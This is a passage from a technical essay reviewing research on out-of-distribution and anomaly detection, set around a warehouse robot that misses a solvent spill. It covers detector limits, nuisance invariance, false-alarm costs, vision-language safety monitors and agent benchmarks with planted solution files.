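Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these scores will solve the underlying problem, because engineers want to know whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, and the scores measure other things. Distance-based detectors measure whether the input's representation is far from the training representations. Logit-based detectors measure whether the network is unsure which known label to choose. Either measurement can be wrong about the input's source.

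In the simplest example, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. The researchers then showed it dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because none of the three labels had required it to learn the difference. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find out how much of this error any detector could avoid, Li and colleagues trained an *oracle* for each of four ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on labelled representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas a real detector has no labelled unfamiliar images to learn from. The oracle still could not fully separate the two groups on difficult collections. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those representations. That is slightly too strong, since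 a non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

They then measured how much a detector loses by giving weight to features that don't help. They reduced the representations to 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best Mahalanobis score on the unfamiliar images at hand. Write $A_M$ for the ordinary Mahalanobis AUROC, $A_R$ for the AUROC after this reduction and $A_O$ for the oracle's. The detector's total shortfall from a perfect score splits into three parts:

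$$1-A_M=\underbrace{(1-A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_R-A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_O-A_R)}_{\text{other}}.$$

Using fewer directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For two of the networks, both vision transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the gap between the detector and the oracle. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar images they need to detect.

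A rough calculation shows how irrelevant features could hide the yellow patch. Suppose the robot's representation has 1,024 independent directions, and one of them records only whether the scene contains yellow. Yellow appears in 2% of training scenes, so this direction adds $0.98/0.02=49$ to the distance of a scene with yellow and almost nothing to that of a scene without it. If the other 1,023 directions follow bell-shaped distributions, together they add about 1,023 to every scene's distance, with a standard deviation of 45. The AUROC for telling yellow scenes from the rest is then about 0.78. With just 32 directions, including the one for yellow, the standard deviation would be about 8 and the AUROC almost 1.

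Logit-based detectors have further problems. A network can have low confidence in its label for a familiar kind of photograph because the photograph shows several objects. The AUROC for telling such photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6. A network can also label an unfamiliar image with high confidence. Detectors did no better than guessing on pictures of striped textures. In tests on 14 networks, logit-based detectors missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average, at thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

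Detection can be even worse for text classifiers. One classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on the kind of data it was trained on. At the same threshold, uncertainty-based detectors missed more than 92% of the inputs from two other datasets.

### Remedies that help only partly

An obvious remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. In *outlier exposure*, engineers collect a set of outliers and train the network to give every label the same probability on them. With $\ell$ for the ordinary training error, $u$ for equal probabilities and $\alpha$ for a weight, training minimizes

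$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{familiar}}\,\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\,\ell(f(x'),u).$$

Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs in the outlier set. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than ten percent on images with altered conditions but the same labels. This trade-off is awkward for the warehouse, where engineers trained the robot specifically to cope with harmless changes of colour. Using oddly coloured floors as outliers would teach it to be unsure about the changes it should tolerate.

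Wang, Vaze and Han confirm in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) that the success of outlier exposure depends on the choice of outliers. The method was almost perfect on standard small tests but struggled on larger ones. They attribute much of the earlier success to overlap between the outliers in training and those in the tests. Engineers can't arrange such an overlap if they don't know what the next danger looks like.

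Adding a label for "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly gave bottles and cans the extra label, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Another approach is to train several networks and raise an alarm when they disagree. Disagreement reflects uncertainty about which model fits the training data. This uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, and with unlimited data the networks would agree completely, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When Li and colleagues approximated this kind of uncertainty with a statistical model of the last layer, more training data made detection worse. However, Lang and colleagues found that disagreement detected the species most distant from the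 training classes better than the maximum logit did. But if all the networks learned from the same route labels, nothing in training required any of them to keep information about floor colour. Dietterich and Guyer therefore argue that the networks need different representations.

Larger networks and more varied training data help, but slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, had learned from images across the internet. On the harder ImageNet test, indistinguishable features still lowered its AUROC by more than five percentage points, and irrelevant features lowered it further. This network is small compared with the leading models of late 2026, so the error may be lower today.

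A generative model seems more promising, because it models the data directly and doesn't depend on task labels. The difficulty is that a low density isn't the same as a high probability of coming from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the overall density of the input. Knowing the density of familiar inputs doesn't determine this ratio, because the numerator depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

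Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct centre scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives larger numbers higher unfamiliarity scores and reaches about 0.92. In this example, a worse description of the familiar data makes a better detector. The researchers observed the same pattern in image representations, where deliberately degrading a fitted model steadily improved detection.

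The critique is most convincing for inputs that closely resemble the training data, like dogs among cats. Existing detectors are still useful, since one with an AUROC of 0.88 is much better than none and takes little compute to run. But good results on test collections are weak evidence that a detector will catch the next danger in a particular warehouse.

### Label blindness

Another way to avoid the task labels is to train a separate detection network without labels. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves that such a detector can fail completely, a problem the paper calls *label blindness*.

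Without human labels, a network learns from a substitute task, such as matching altered copies of an image in contrastive learning. Suppose the input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the substitute task depends only on $x_1$. Suppose also that training finds a representation $z$ that keeps everything the substitute task needs and nothing more. Then

$$I(x_2;z)=0,$$

so no detector that uses $z$ can notice a new value of $x_2$. Choosing the training images according to $x_2$ doesn't help either, because the two parts are independent and selecting by one says nothing about the other.

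For the warehouse, let $x_1$ be the layout of the aisles and $x_2$ the floor colour. The proof concerns training without labels, but Achille and Soatto's result on minimal representations suggests the same for a network that learns routes from labels. In practice the network may be only partly blind to the floor colour, since Hermann and Lampinen's networks retained some information about features they didn't need.

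Common tests can miss the problem because almost any feature separates, for example, familiar images of handwritten digits from unfamiliar images of animals. Yang and colleagues therefore designed *adjacent* tests by holding back a quarter of the classes in a single collection, so an unfamiliar image could show a known face with a new expression. The table gives AUROC for several detectors.

| Detector | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
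|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with labels, highest probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| Matching altered copies, Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 |
| Predicting an image's rotation, Mahalanobis | 0.466 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| Generative model that fills gaps | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 |

Most of the detectors that didn't use labels performed close to chance. The classifier that used labels did better, but it still missed 81% to 89% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

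Yang and colleagues also give a reason to expect such cases in practice. Nobody can collect data from the future, so a training set is never a random sample over time. Medical images collected today include no diseases that first appear next year, and those diseases may look much like present ones. The solvent spill similarly arrives after the training data was collected and shares almost everything with an ordinary warehouse scene. Detectors that don't use labels remain useful where unfamiliar inputs look clearly different, or where the substitute task happens to need the relevant features.

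### Asking a model with broader knowledge

The main reply to these results is that the detector can also learn from data outside the task. A vision-language model is trained on a vast range of pictures and text, probably including chemical spills and warning signs. Engineers could show it the camera image and ask whether anything looks dangerous, so it would matter much less that nobody taught the route planner about spills.

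Experiments by Yang and colleagues partly support this reply. The researchers also tested CLIPN, a detector that builds on a network pretrained on captioned images and needs no training on the collections in question. Its best score out of three was 0.811 on cars and 0.849 on food, well above the classifier with labels. On facial expressions, its best score was only 0.587, well below the classifier. The researchers attribute the difference to the captions. Many pretraining pictures of cars came with the make and model, whereas captions about anger could accompany pictures without a face, such as an angry fist. Broad training therefore helps most when people have already described the relevant difference in the same terms.

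By that reasoning, a vision-language model should recognize a glossy pool under a leaking drum as a spill. But it would lack the information that yellow indicates solvent in this warehouse, so it would probably describe a dried spill that looked like old tape as tape.

Tests on robots show how a safety check of this kind can fail. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe scenes with unsafe twins to separate a robot's ability to recognize danger from its ability to carry out the movement. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. Further training on safe scenes made the models better at their tasks but also led them to carry out more hazardous actions in the unsafe twins. A vision-language model that checked the scene during operation missed some dangers, so the robot missed them too. Training the robot models to refuse dangerous tasks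 led them to react to surface patterns instead of the danger itself. The same trends appeared on a physical robot arm.

Some blind spots may come from basic perception, which is still less reliable than current models' reputation suggests. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same prompt. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

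The researchers started from prompts that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test concentrates on weaknesses and these figures don't estimate how often a model would miss a spill. With four tries, and credit for any success, the five best models solved every group of related prompts, so they seem to have the ability but not use it every time. A monitor that examines several frames and raises an alarm if any of them looks dangerous might therefore miss less but give more false alarms. Frames from a moving robot are very similar, though, so mistakes could repeat from one to the next.

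*StateSight* (2026) also points to perception as a source of errors. It tests whether vision-language models can reconstruct spatial arrangements from pictures, and their most common mistake was misreading or wrongly reconstructing the picture, ahead of reasoning errors. But a model can fail even when it has encoded the right information, as Veikherman and colleagues found for the colours and shapes of objects. So an engineer who gets no warning from such a monitor can't conclude that the spill was invisible to it.

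### Monitors that have to be fast

A robot monitor also has to respond in time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a slow diagnosis may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels three metres while a model takes two seconds to respond. One faster method in the survey returns the robot to a safe state when it detects a physical stall. This method doesn't need to understand the scene, but by the time a robot stalls or skids on solvent, it has already driven into the solvent.

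Other monitors watch the robot's behaviour instead of looking for danger. *OGAM* (2026) compares a run with earlier ones and stops the robot if it deviates for too long. It sets the threshold from successful runs alone, aiming for false stops in at most about 5% of them. It therefore needs no examples of failure, and it can catch a robot that has lost track of its task. It would probably not help with the yellow patch, because a robot that drives steadily through the spill behaves just as it did on its successful trips over old tape.

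The engineers could combine a fast detector with a slower vision-language model. The detector would compare small areas of the floor with the training images, using a broad encoder that a probe has shown to preserve colour. If an area looked unfamiliar, the robot would slow down and send the image to the larger model. This arrangement is inferred from separate results, and none of the studies tested it as a whole. Because the larger model would otherwise never receive images that the fast detector accepted, the engineers should also send it a random sample of ordinary-looking scenes, including some with yellow tape.

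## Deciding which changes should not raise an alarm

A detector that reacts to every unfamiliar sight will react to new lamps, new packaging and the orange doormat. Engineers therefore often train the detector itself to ignore nuisance features. The case for doing this in the warehouse is strong, even though it sounds like a way to miss the next yellow patch. Detectors that ignore nuisances give fewer false alarms and often catch more unfamiliar objects.

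### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They then tested a logit-based OOD detector on two kinds of unfamiliar image: those with a familiar background but no bird, such as an empty lake, and those with neither, such as photographs of house numbers. They also varied how often a bird's background matched its habitat in training. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images the detector missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

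| Unfamiliar images | 50% matching | 70% matching | 90% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water without birds | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| House numbers | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The landscapes were the hardest to detect throughout. Their results varied by about 12 points between runs, so their rise from 60% to 74% is only suggestive. The rise for other scenes is much larger.

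The classifier labelled 93.9% of the water landscapes as waterbirds. The background alone was enough for a confident answer, which does not trigger this kind of alarm, as the familiarity hypothesis would predict. The same happened with photographs of celebrities, where the classifier had to recognize grey hair and most of the grey-haired people in training were men. It labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired, and the detector missed 71% of them, compared with 6% to 19% of images without faces.

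If green floors had led to the loading bays at the robot's training sites, the robot could likewise confidently choose "straight on" when a hose is lying on a green floor. In this case, it would miss the hazard because it relies too much on colour.

Measuring distances between representations instead of using the logits helped mainly with the easier images. On Waterbirds with 70% matching, the Mahalanobis detector missed 0.8% of images with new backgrounds, while a detector based on the highest probability missed 47.5%. On landscapes, the Mahalanobis detector missed 69.4% and the other missed 74.7%.

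Ming and colleagues also proved that invariance training can leave the problem in place. In their model, features follow bell curves and the classifier is linear. As Rosenfeld and colleagues found for IRM, a classifier trained in too few environments can pass as invariant while still using some combination $s$ of the background features. For an image with no real evidence about the label, such a classifier gives label 1 the probability

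$$\sigma\!\left(2\beta s+\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of training images with label 1 and $\beta$ is the strength of the link between $s$ and the label. If the two labels are equally common and $2\beta s=3$, the classifier is 95% sure of a bird that isn't there.

### Breaking the link between background and label

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) give two reasons for these failures. A classifier may base its answer on the background, so a familiar background produces a familiar answer. Even if the answer doesn't depend on the background, the representation may still contain information about it, and irrelevant features like this can hide an unfamiliar object from a distance-based detector.

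Their remedy for the first problem is to weight the training images. An image with label $y$ and nuisance value $z$ gets the weight

$$w=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid z)}.$$

Suppose half of all the birds are waterbirds, but 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds. A waterbird on water gets a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$, and a landbird on water gets $0.5/0.1=5$. In the weighted data, the two kinds of bird are equally common on water, so the background no longer helps predict the label.

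For detectors that use the representation $r(x)$, they add a penalty:

$$\text{weighted classification error}+\lambda\, I(z;\,r(x),y).$$

A second network estimates the mutual information $I$ in the weighted data and trains again after every step of the main network. The weighting matters here too because bird and background go together in the original data, so a representation that fully hid the background would also have to hide the bird. Adversarial removal has this weakness, and Zhang and Ranganath blame it for the method's failure to improve detection. Arjovsky and colleagues also criticized the method.

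On Waterbirds with 70% matching, weighting raised the AUROC for detecting landscapes from 0.821 to 0.869. In earlier tests by Ming and colleagues, IRM, adversarial removal and three similar methods scored between 0.811 and 0.829, compared with 0.810 for ordinary training. The scores depend heavily on the random choices made in building Waterbirds, but weighting also helped on three other versions of the dataset. Engineers may not need to label the backgrounds, because using the outer border of each image instead worked about as well.

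Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, got a similar benefit by changing the data. Each digit in their training set had its own colour 80% of the time. In the first version, the remaining digits had colours that belonged to other digits, which taught the network that colour was unreliable. In the second, they had colours that did not appear in the other 80%. The score for detecting an unseen digit in a familiar colour was 46.6 in the first version and 7.7 in the second.

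Newer methods have reduced the problem further. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* creates artificial outliers by disturbing the parts of an image that matter most for the label and leaving the rest unchanged. With about 90% matching on Waterbirds, the resulting detector missed only 11.4% of landscapes, but it missed 46.6% of bald men. It is also sensitive to its settings, and changing one of them raised the Waterbirds miss rate to 34% or 52%. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds tests with several misleading features at once, such as a background and an object that usually appears with the label.

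### Telling an anomaly detector what to ignore

An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples, so it has no task labels to indicate which differences matter. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) gives the example of a city traffic camera whose training videos show only women driving taxis and only men driving buses. A woman driving a bus lawfully would then look like an anomaly. Operators can't list every kind of bad driving in advance, but they can specify gender as an attribute to ignore.

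Red PANDA requires a label for the ignored attribute on every training image. It then works in three steps:

1. A network learns to tell images apart, but only compares images with the same value of the attribute. The attribute therefore doesn't help, and the network has little reason to represent it.
2. A second network has to rebuild each image from its representation and the attribute's value. This encourages the representation to keep everything else.
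3. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest normal training image.

To test it, Cohen and colleagues left some harmless combinations, which they call *pseudo-anomalies*, out of the training data. One example is a known car seen from a new angle. A good detector should give true anomalies high scores and score pseudo-anomalies the same as familiar images, so its AUROC for separating pseudo-anomalies from familiar images should be 0.5. The table compares Red PANDA with whichever other method was best at finding true anomalies.

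| Images (ignored attribute) | True anomalies, other method | True anomalies, Red PANDA | Pseudo-anomalies, other method | Pseudo-anomalies, Red PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (viewing angle) | 0.946 | 0.985 | 0.564 | 0.506 |
| Toys (viewing angle) | 0.948 | 0.953 | 0.870 | 0.581 |
| Shoes (photo or sketch) | 0.574 | 0.781 | 0.873 | 0.711 |

The benefit is clearest with the toys. Both methods found nearly all the true anomalies, but the other method also flagged most new viewing angles as unusual.

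Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, describe the same danger in banking. If most transactions in the training data happen during business hours, a detector may rely on the time of day. It then flags honest customers who are active at night and misses fraud during the day. But they also warn against discarding too much information. Suppose two measurements are always equal in normal data, so the second seems redundant. A representation that keeps only the first can't distinguish the normal pair (1, 1) from the anomalous pair (1, 2).

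Other methods don't need anyone to name the attribute. In *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues start with a large pretrained network, measure how much each of its features varies between training environments, and drop the ones that vary most. They want a self-driving car to ignore unfamiliar styles of house but hand control to the driver at an unfamiliar type of bridge. Their method improved AUROC by up to 8 points, but the largest gain only raised one detector from 0.419 to 0.499, which is no better than guessing. A more useful gain came on an artificial dataset with a strong misleading link, where another detector rose from 0.798 to 0.851.

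Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*, create artificial anomalies by distorting the most important part of each normal image. They also change the colours of both normal and distorted images without changing their labels, which teaches the detector to ignore colour. On twelve pairs of datasets that differed in style, their method averaged an AUROC of 0.766 under the new style, compared with 0.639 for the best earlier method. One pair consisted of brain scans with and without the skull, a difference that a detector in a hospital should clearly ignore. A detector that scored 0.986 on scans in the original style fell to 0.437 on the new style, which is worse than guessing. Their method scored 0.790 on the new style.

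### How physicists keep the nuisance for a second test

At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists search for new particles in jets, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. An anomaly detector first filters out jets that look like known physics. The physicists then compare the masses of the remaining jets with the masses they expect, and a new particle would show up as a bump. If the anomaly score depends on mass, the filter can create a bump where there is no new particle. Gandrakota points out in *Robust anomaly detection using NuRD* that this dependence can also hide new physics, because the detector may mistake the new physics for a known background.

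Gandrakota, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning*, applied the weighting and the information penalty to this problem, with mass as the feature to ignore. Jets from top quarks, which are known particles, stood in for jets from new particles. The new detector reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the maximum logit, compared with 0.881 for an earlier detector. A measure of how much the filter distorted the masses, where zero means no distortion, fell from 0.255 to 0.168. The new detector also learned from a second type of known jet, so ignoring mass doesn't account for all of the improvement in AUROC.

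The physicists ignore mass in the filter but keep it for the final test, and they call it a "search feature" instead of a nuisance. The warehouse could do the same by pairing a detector that ignores colour with a separate record of floor colours, which the engineers check for changes.

The analogy has limits, because the physicists' test works on large numbers of jets. If 2,000 harmless scenes a day have a new look, that number can easily change by 45 from one day to the next by chance, so two extra hazards wouldn't stand out. In the solvent example, yellow doesn't become more common, so there would be no bump.

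### When silence counts as success

The detectors in these studies do well at the task their designers set, which assumes that the list of meaningful changes stays fixed. Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume that the nuisance attribute never affects whether an image is an anomaly. Carvalho and colleagues define style features in much the same way. Smeu and colleagues use the training environments to identify style features, and treat a feature that varied a lot between them as style from then on.

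If floor colour is on the list of nuisances, this scoring treats the yellow patch as a pseudo-anomaly, because the spill differs from a dry floor only in colour. A detector gets full marks for raising no alarm and loses them for raising one, so the detector that lets the robot drive into the solvent would score higher.

None of these studies tests a nuisance that later becomes dangerous. The closest is an experiment by Zhang and Ranganath, who trained networks on red and green digits, using only 0 and 1, and tested detectors on blue digits from 2 to 9, so both the colour and the shape were new. With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.995. After training with weighting and the penalty on colour information, it averaged 0.650, with large differences between runs. Zhang and Ranganath think the lost colour information probably contributed, along with an unusual feature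 of this dataset and difficulties in training.

The evidence is mixed, though. On the same blue digits, the same training raised the AUROC of a detector based on the highest probability from 0.736 to 0.943. When the link between colour and label was stronger, the Mahalanobis score fell much less, from 0.999 to 0.923. The penalty also left much of the nuisance information in place. On Waterbirds with 70% matching, the AUROC for predicting the background from the representation fell only from 0.92 to 0.74. Zhang and Ranganath suspect that removing more would improve detection further. Removing more may help detect landscapes without birds, but it would make a warning that depends on the background harder to detect.

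Both sides can accept the same experiments. They disagree about whether today's list of nuisances will still be right after deployment, and the answer may depend on why a feature is on the list. An operator who ignores a driver's gender for moral or legal reasons should keep ignoring it even if gender later becomes correlated with accidents. The warehouse engineers have only observed that floor colour hasn't mattered so far. A new solvent could make it matter, so they need a way to revise the list.

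### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose the warehouse robots record 10,000 scenes a day. Of these, 2,000 have a harmless new look, such as different packaging or a replaced lamp, and five contain a new hazard. Two of the hazards can be recognised only by their colour. The detection rates below are invented for illustration.

| Detector | Harmless new looks flagged | False alarms | Hazards caught |
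|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 50% | 1,000 | 90% of 5, or 4.5 |
| Colour-blind | 1% | 20 | 90% of 3, or 2.7 |

The sensitive detector catches 1.8 more hazards a day than the colour-blind one but also raises 980 more false alarms, or about 540 for each additional hazard. One in 223 of its alarms is real, compared with one in eight for the colour-blind detector. If a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, checking takes more than eight hours a day with the sensitive detector and about ten minutes with the colour-blind one.

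Eight hours of checking may be worthwhile to avoid two accidents, if a false alarm requires nothing more than the check. But a robot that stops at every alarm would also be interrupted 1,000 times. People also become less attentive when nearly every alarm is false. If reviewers overlooked 40% of the real hazards among the sensitive detector's alarms, they would catch only 2.7, no more than an attentive reviewer would catch with the colour-blind detector.

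The table also favours the sensitive detector by assuming that reacting to colour doesn't make it worse at noticing objects. If it instead missed 74% of the three hazards that don't depend on colour, the rate that Ming and colleagues measured for landscapes, it would catch 0.8 of those three and 1.8 of the other two, or 2.6 in total. That would make it worse than the colour-blind detector in both columns. Waterbirds is a poor guide to any particular warehouse, but engineers should measure this effect before assuming that a more sensitive detector is safer.

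Both rows also exclude alarms on the 7,995 ordinary scenes. Researchers commonly set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. At that setting, each detector would add about 400 false alarms a day, 20 times the colour-blind detector's total in the table. The warehouse would therefore need a threshold that flags far fewer ordinary scenes.

### Two detectors and a slower review

The engineers can use more than one detector. The comparison below uses the same invented rates, and none of the studies tested these arrangements on a warning signal. In the third row, a separate colour detector with a strict threshold flags 10% of harmless new looks and catches half of the hazards visible only by colour. In the last row, the colour-blind detector raises immediate alarms, and people review the sensitive detector's other alarms later.

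| Arrangement | Immediate false alarms | Hazards caught at once | Harmless scenes for later review | Hazards found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive only | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour-blind only | 20 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour-blind plus strict colour detector | up to 220 | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour-blind, with delayed review | 20 | 2.7 | up to 1,000 | 1.8 |

The strict colour detector raises 200 false alarms for its one extra hazard, compared with 540 per hazard for the sensitive detector. The two detectors need separate thresholds because, if the engineers added the scores, the many harmless colour changes would force them to raise the common threshold, and the system might then miss a new object with ordinary colours.

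The colour detector also needs an input that still contains colour. The method of Smeu and colleagues could provide one with little extra computation, because it selects features from a pretrained network without changing the network, and the features it drops remain available. In their tests, the top 5% of those dropped features identified the background almost as well as the whole representation did, so a second detector could monitor them.

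Delayed review finds the most hazards for the fewest interruptions, but it doesn't protect the first robot to reach a hazard. If people review the scenes every four hours, a spill goes unseen for two hours on average. That delay is acceptable for a hazard that damages tyres slowly, but not for one that could injure someone at the first encounter.

Grouping similar scenes makes the review shorter. A thousand flagged scenes might come from 40 causes, such as one new lamp that appears in 60 images. A reviewer could look at a few images from each group instead of all 1,000. A yellow spill could end up in the same group as new yellow tape, so the reviewer should see the least typical images in each group as well as the most typical. An approval should apply only to a particular place and period, so that approving the tape doesn't permanently stop alarms about yellow everywhere.

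Checking scenes at random is a poor substitute, because a random sample of 100 of the day's 10,000 scenes has only about a 2% chance of including either of the two hazards visible only by colour. Random checks are still useful for estimating how often a detector is wrong about common scenes.

Physicists sometimes set a different threshold for each range of masses, so that every range has the same rate of false alarms. The warehouse could do the same for each floor colour. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the 200 scenes a day with yellow would produce about two false alarms, so old tape wouldn't fill the queue. The drawback is that yellow itself would no longer make an alarm more likely. But if the yellow scenes produced ten alarms in a day instead of two, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and someone should check the floor.

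## Getting an agent to act on what it notices

An alarm prevents an accident only if the agent changes its behavior in response. The warehouse robot could log a probable spill and still drive through it, because its task is to deliver boxes. Tests on current agents show that failures like this are common. Even an agent that responds reliably needs a way to decide what to do when nobody knows what the signal means.

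### A solution left in plain view

The most direct measurements come from software agents, which are language models that issue commands to a computer. In three benchmarks for such agents, Engländer and colleagues planted the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, a method they call *solution injection*. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench, where agents fix real software bugs, the solution was a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing messages and calendars, it was an extra command listed in the help text.

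The researchers counted a *discovery* when the file or command appeared in the output of something the agent ran. They counted an *interaction* when the agent opened or ran the file, or called the command. Each agent tried each task ten times. If it interacted in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts picked at random includes an interaction is

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

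The average of this over all tasks is *interaction@k*, and *discovery@k* works the same way. An agent that interacted in four of ten attempts scores 40% for one attempt and 83% for three. The table gives the single-attempt ranges for three models.

| Benchmark | Discovered the solution | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

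The agents completed far fewer tasks than they could have because they ignored the solutions. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of the original Terminal-Bench tasks and 55.9% with the file present. When the researchers told it to look for the file and run it, it completed 81.7%, so it could use the file.

Giving the file a more explicit name didn't help either. On SWE-Bench, the model interacted with a file called "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md" in 7% of attempts, about as often as with one called "SOLUTION.sh".

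To find out whether the agents distrusted the solution, the researchers had another language model read the agent's written reasoning for three turns after each discovery. In half of the Terminal-Bench attempts where gpt-oss-120b left the solution alone, its reasoning did not mention the solution. In another 45% it mentioned the solution but planned nothing, and in 5% it preferred to solve the task itself, but it never suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in 97% of such attempts.

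When the agent mentioned the solution and moved on, it clearly failed to act on a signal. The other cases may be closer to an unused signal, although written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes. Interaction with the solution rose from 37% to 53% when the researchers inserted a message at the moment of discovery, asking whether anything the agent had observed could be relevant. They could time this message because they knew where the solution was. In a warehouse, a detector would have to trigger the message at the right moment.

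### Tools, effort, prompts and training

Giving agents a dedicated file editor made them less likely to use what they found. In one software framework, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the planted solution in 16% of SWE-Bench attempts when it had only a command line, and in 8% when it had the editor. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the editor leads agents to start a learned editing routine before they have looked around. But removing the editor would be a poor remedy, because the success rate on the original SWE-Bench tasks in that framework was 51% with it and 6% without it.

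On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning raised interaction from 11% at the low setting to 28% at medium and 37% at high. The share of discovered solutions that the agent used also rose, from 18% to 46%, so the increase wasn't only due to finding more solutions. On AppWorld, interaction stayed near zero at every setting.

Prompts also increased interaction on Terminal-Bench, from 23% with a basic prompt to 29% with an instruction to explore first and 37% with an instruction to investigate every file. The last prompt also produced the best single-attempt results on the original tasks, 44.5% against 40% for the basic one. A moving robot, though, couldn't investigate every object in view.

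Narrow training had the opposite effect. The researchers fine-tuned one model on varied command-line tasks and another on AppWorld tasks alone, then tested both on AppWorld. The narrowly trained model completed 44% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 35% for the broadly trained one. But over ten attempts, it interacted with the solution on only 27% of tasks, while the broadly trained model did so on 42%. The researchers also tried three ways to train for curiosity directly, such as removing files during a task and putting them back, but none increased interaction.

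*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that this weakness comes from how such agents work. A language model's weights stay fixed while it acts, and making its choices more random only varies which outputs it produces. The paper would call an agent curious only if it predicted how its environment would respond, learned from its errors, and chose actions expected to improve its predictions. This proposal is untested, but it fits Engländer and colleagues' finding that changing the randomness of the model's choices had almost no effect on interaction.

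### Radiologists and the gorilla

People also overlook things in plain view while concentrating on something else, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last set of scans. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

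Expertise offers little protection against missing the unexpected. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies and found that 62% of novices and 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did, and interpreted this as a sign of skill, because experts filter out what doesn't matter for the comparison. The engineers likewise trained their robot to ignore floor colour because it didn't matter for the task.

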